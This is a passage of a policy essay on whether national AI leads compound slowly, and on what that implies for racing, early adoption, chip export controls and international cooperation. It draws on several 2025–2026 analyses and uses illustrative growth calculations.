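A country trying to keep up can invest more, but investment alone is a costly way to do it. At a return of 10 percent, the country has to invest an extra 10 percent of its output every year to grow about one percentage point faster. Spending on particular industries may achieve more. Harvard's D3 research institute describes how the Chinese city of Liuzhou put 200 million yuan into the robot maker UBTECH. The company's plant there reportedly went from its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 to its thousandth that December.

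Copying is cheaper than inventing. Ding cites an estimate that 93 percent of TFP growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. The share is probably lower for the United States, which does much of the world's research, but even leaders rely heavily on other countries' ideas. Suppose the leader's own efforts would add one point a year to its lead, and the follower closes 2 percent of the gap each year, the rate earlier studies found for countries with similar policies. After 50 years the lead is about 37 percent, compared with 64 percent if the follower did no catching up, and it never exceeds 65 percent.

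Rivals can also form alliances. If the slower country gains a partner half its size with the same growth rate, the two together remain larger than the leader for about 41 years. This estimate overstates their strength, because allies rarely pool everything they have.

Restricting trade is a riskier response. A follower that shuts out the leader's AI systems protects its own suppliers and deprives the leader of customers and data, but it also deprives its own firms of the best tools. That loss could be large for a country that gets most of its new knowledge from abroad. Containment, a similar policy, had little effect in RAND's simulations.

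### Rival views of the contest

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a *Foreign Affairs* essay by former US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, reprinted on the website Kritik Bakis. Sullivan and Feldman consider eight possible worlds rather than relying on one forecast. The worlds differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The table shows their advice to the United States for the four worlds without superintelligence, which fit a slow lead best.

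| | China races for the frontier | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up is hard | Fund research and industry for the long term, push adoption at home and abroad, keep export controls | Use a comfortable lead to spread the gains at home, and give partners selective access |
| Catching up is easy | Finance AI infrastructure abroad, license safe models widely, expect little from export controls | Make American and allied systems the world's default before cheap Chinese ones |

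The framework helps expose hidden assumptions, but its second question does not distinguish copying models from copying the skill of using them. The argument for a slow lead concerns the skill. Sullivan and Feldman also use "diffusion" mostly to mean the spread of American systems to other countries, whereas Ding means spread within one's own economy. These two kinds of diffusion can conflict, because exporting AI systems earns money and influence but also lets foreign firms start building their own know-how.

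Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, accepts Ding's view of AI competition as a marathon, but subtracts the cost of accidents, misuse and social disruption from the gains. In his hypothetical example, a late starter whose costs are 5 percent lower can overtake the country that got advanced AI first.

The result depends on how large the costs are. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the leader starts ten years early. If the leader's costs are 95 a year, it nets 5. A follower with 5 percent lower costs nets 9.75 and overtakes the leader's total gain within 11 years of starting. If the leader's costs are only 20, it nets 80 and the follower 81, so overtaking takes 800 years. Jackson describes the costs of incidents so far as relatively modest. His argument is therefore weak as a forecast for today's AI, but it would become important if the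 costs of accidents came close to cancelling out the benefits.

Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, recommends that the United States plan for a marathon because this would let it speed up or slow down as evidence arrives. An all-out sprint might mean giving up new fighter aircraft or submarines, and a sceptical policy would leave few options if AI proved decisive. When he wrote this in August 2025, Webster considered AGI unlikely in the near term. The case for staying flexible is weaker if a government would have little time to change course.

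Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development is not a race at all, because it has no finish line and a leader's progress helps its competitors. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched the model four months later.

This is good evidence about models but weaker evidence about adoption. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, partly because they depend on unwritten manufacturing knowledge. A well-run firm's knowledge of how to use AI is also largely unwritten, although developing it takes far less capital.

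### Does a slow payoff remove the reason to race?

If an AI lead grows slowly, governments have no reason to hurry to gain a lead of a few months. Even if premise 2 is true and the 0.5 percent lead from a six-month head start doubles every 20 years, it will still be less than 3 percent after 50 years. A country would gain very little by cutting short its safety tests to save those months.

A delay of several years is different because, at one extra point of growth a year, a three-year start gives a lead of 3 percent. At the same rate of compounding, that lead grows to 17 percent after 50 years. If premise 2 is false and the follower catches up steadily, the lead shrinks instead. The case for not hurrying is therefore stronger when leads do not compound, and slow compounding is a mild reason to start early.

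The inference also covers only economic reasons to race. Slow economic growth has no bearing on the dispute over military reasons. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Arbel and Tokson reply that such an advantage would be temporary, and that racing could frighten a rival into striking first.

Self-improving AI would be another exception. Arbel and Tokson doubt it would produce a durable lead because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. If they are wrong, the lead would no longer be slow, and an argument that assumes a slow lead would not help decide how to respond.

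### Does it justify early adoption and denial?

Adopting AI early and keeping it from rivals are separate policies that need different premises. The opposite inference is that a country should do both, because small advantages build up.

The case for early adoption requires only that AI's benefits exceed its costs. A country that adopts three years sooner then gets three more years of those benefits, even if everyone else later catches up. *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the benefits of innovation often compound, so the speed of adoption may matter more than whose models are better. Compounding strengthens the case for adopting early, but the case doesn't depend on it. The main reason to wait is that some early work quickly becomes obsolete.

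Denying rivals access is much harder to justify. The leader has little need to withhold know-how if it is hard to copy, as premise 3 claims, and otherwise it will probably leak anyway. Denial makes most sense for something physical and scarce that rivals cannot replace, which is why the policy debate is about chips. A shortage of chips also limits how much a country's firms learn from using AI.

Anthropic makes the fullest case for this policy. It argues that computing power lets developers run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that this compounds into a durable lead. It cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightens controls and acts against companies that train on American models' answers.

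Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, but the gap in chip production is real. However, its case for denial assumes a fast contest, because it depends on the hardware loop and on AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. The paper concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster, which is close to Ding's view.

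The record of chip controls is hard to interpret because nobody knows how large the gap between American and Chinese models would have been without them. Asia Society reports that the gap shrank from 12 to 14 months to about two or three while the controls tightened, though Epoch AI's average of seven months implies a smaller change. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The smuggling shows that enforcement has been poor, but also that Chinese buyers badly want these chips, so better enforcement might have more effect.

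The American government is trying to close some of the gaps. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports a November rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The rule came in the week of President Trump's planned visit to China and amid disagreement within his administration, according to *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

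Controls may also become less effective as rivals develop substitutes. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* warns that they "have a half-life". If controls cut a rival's growth by half a percentage point a year for ten years and then stop working, the leader ends up about 5 percent larger relative to the rival than it would otherwise have been. The leader has to weigh that modest gain against lost sales, possible retaliation and the knowledge it no longer receives from the rival.

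### Cooperation when gains spill over

Whether openness is worthwhile depends on what a government wants. In the hypothetical case below, two countries start with an income of 1. Each benefits from the other's discoveries when they trade and share research, and the follower benefits more.

| | Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Leader's income after 50 years | Follower's income after 50 years | Ratio |
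|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 3.0% | 2.5% | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.28 |
| Closed | 2.5% | 1.5% | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.63 |

If the leader closes itself off, it gets a larger lead but ends up more than a fifth poorer than if it had stayed open. A government that cares mainly about its citizens' incomes should choose openness. One that fears its rival might accept the loss, especially if it expects a war. The more easily know-how spreads, the more both sides gain from openness and the less durable the lead is, so premise 3 largely determines how costly denial is.

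A slow contest also makes agreements easier to keep. If breaking one gains a country about 1 percent a year, the other side has time to notice and respond before the balance changes much. Sullivan and Feldman think a deal to limit AI development would be fragile in a race to superintelligence, where cheating might bring a permanent advantage.

Arbel and Tokson favour shared safety standards and international agreements on military AI. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Neither side offers much evidence for its view of when rivals cooperate. Still, safety is a more promising subject for agreement than access to chips. In Jackson's worse scenarios, accidents spread across borders, so each country gains from the other's precautions. Countries can also share methods for preventing accidents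 without giving away much of an economic lead.
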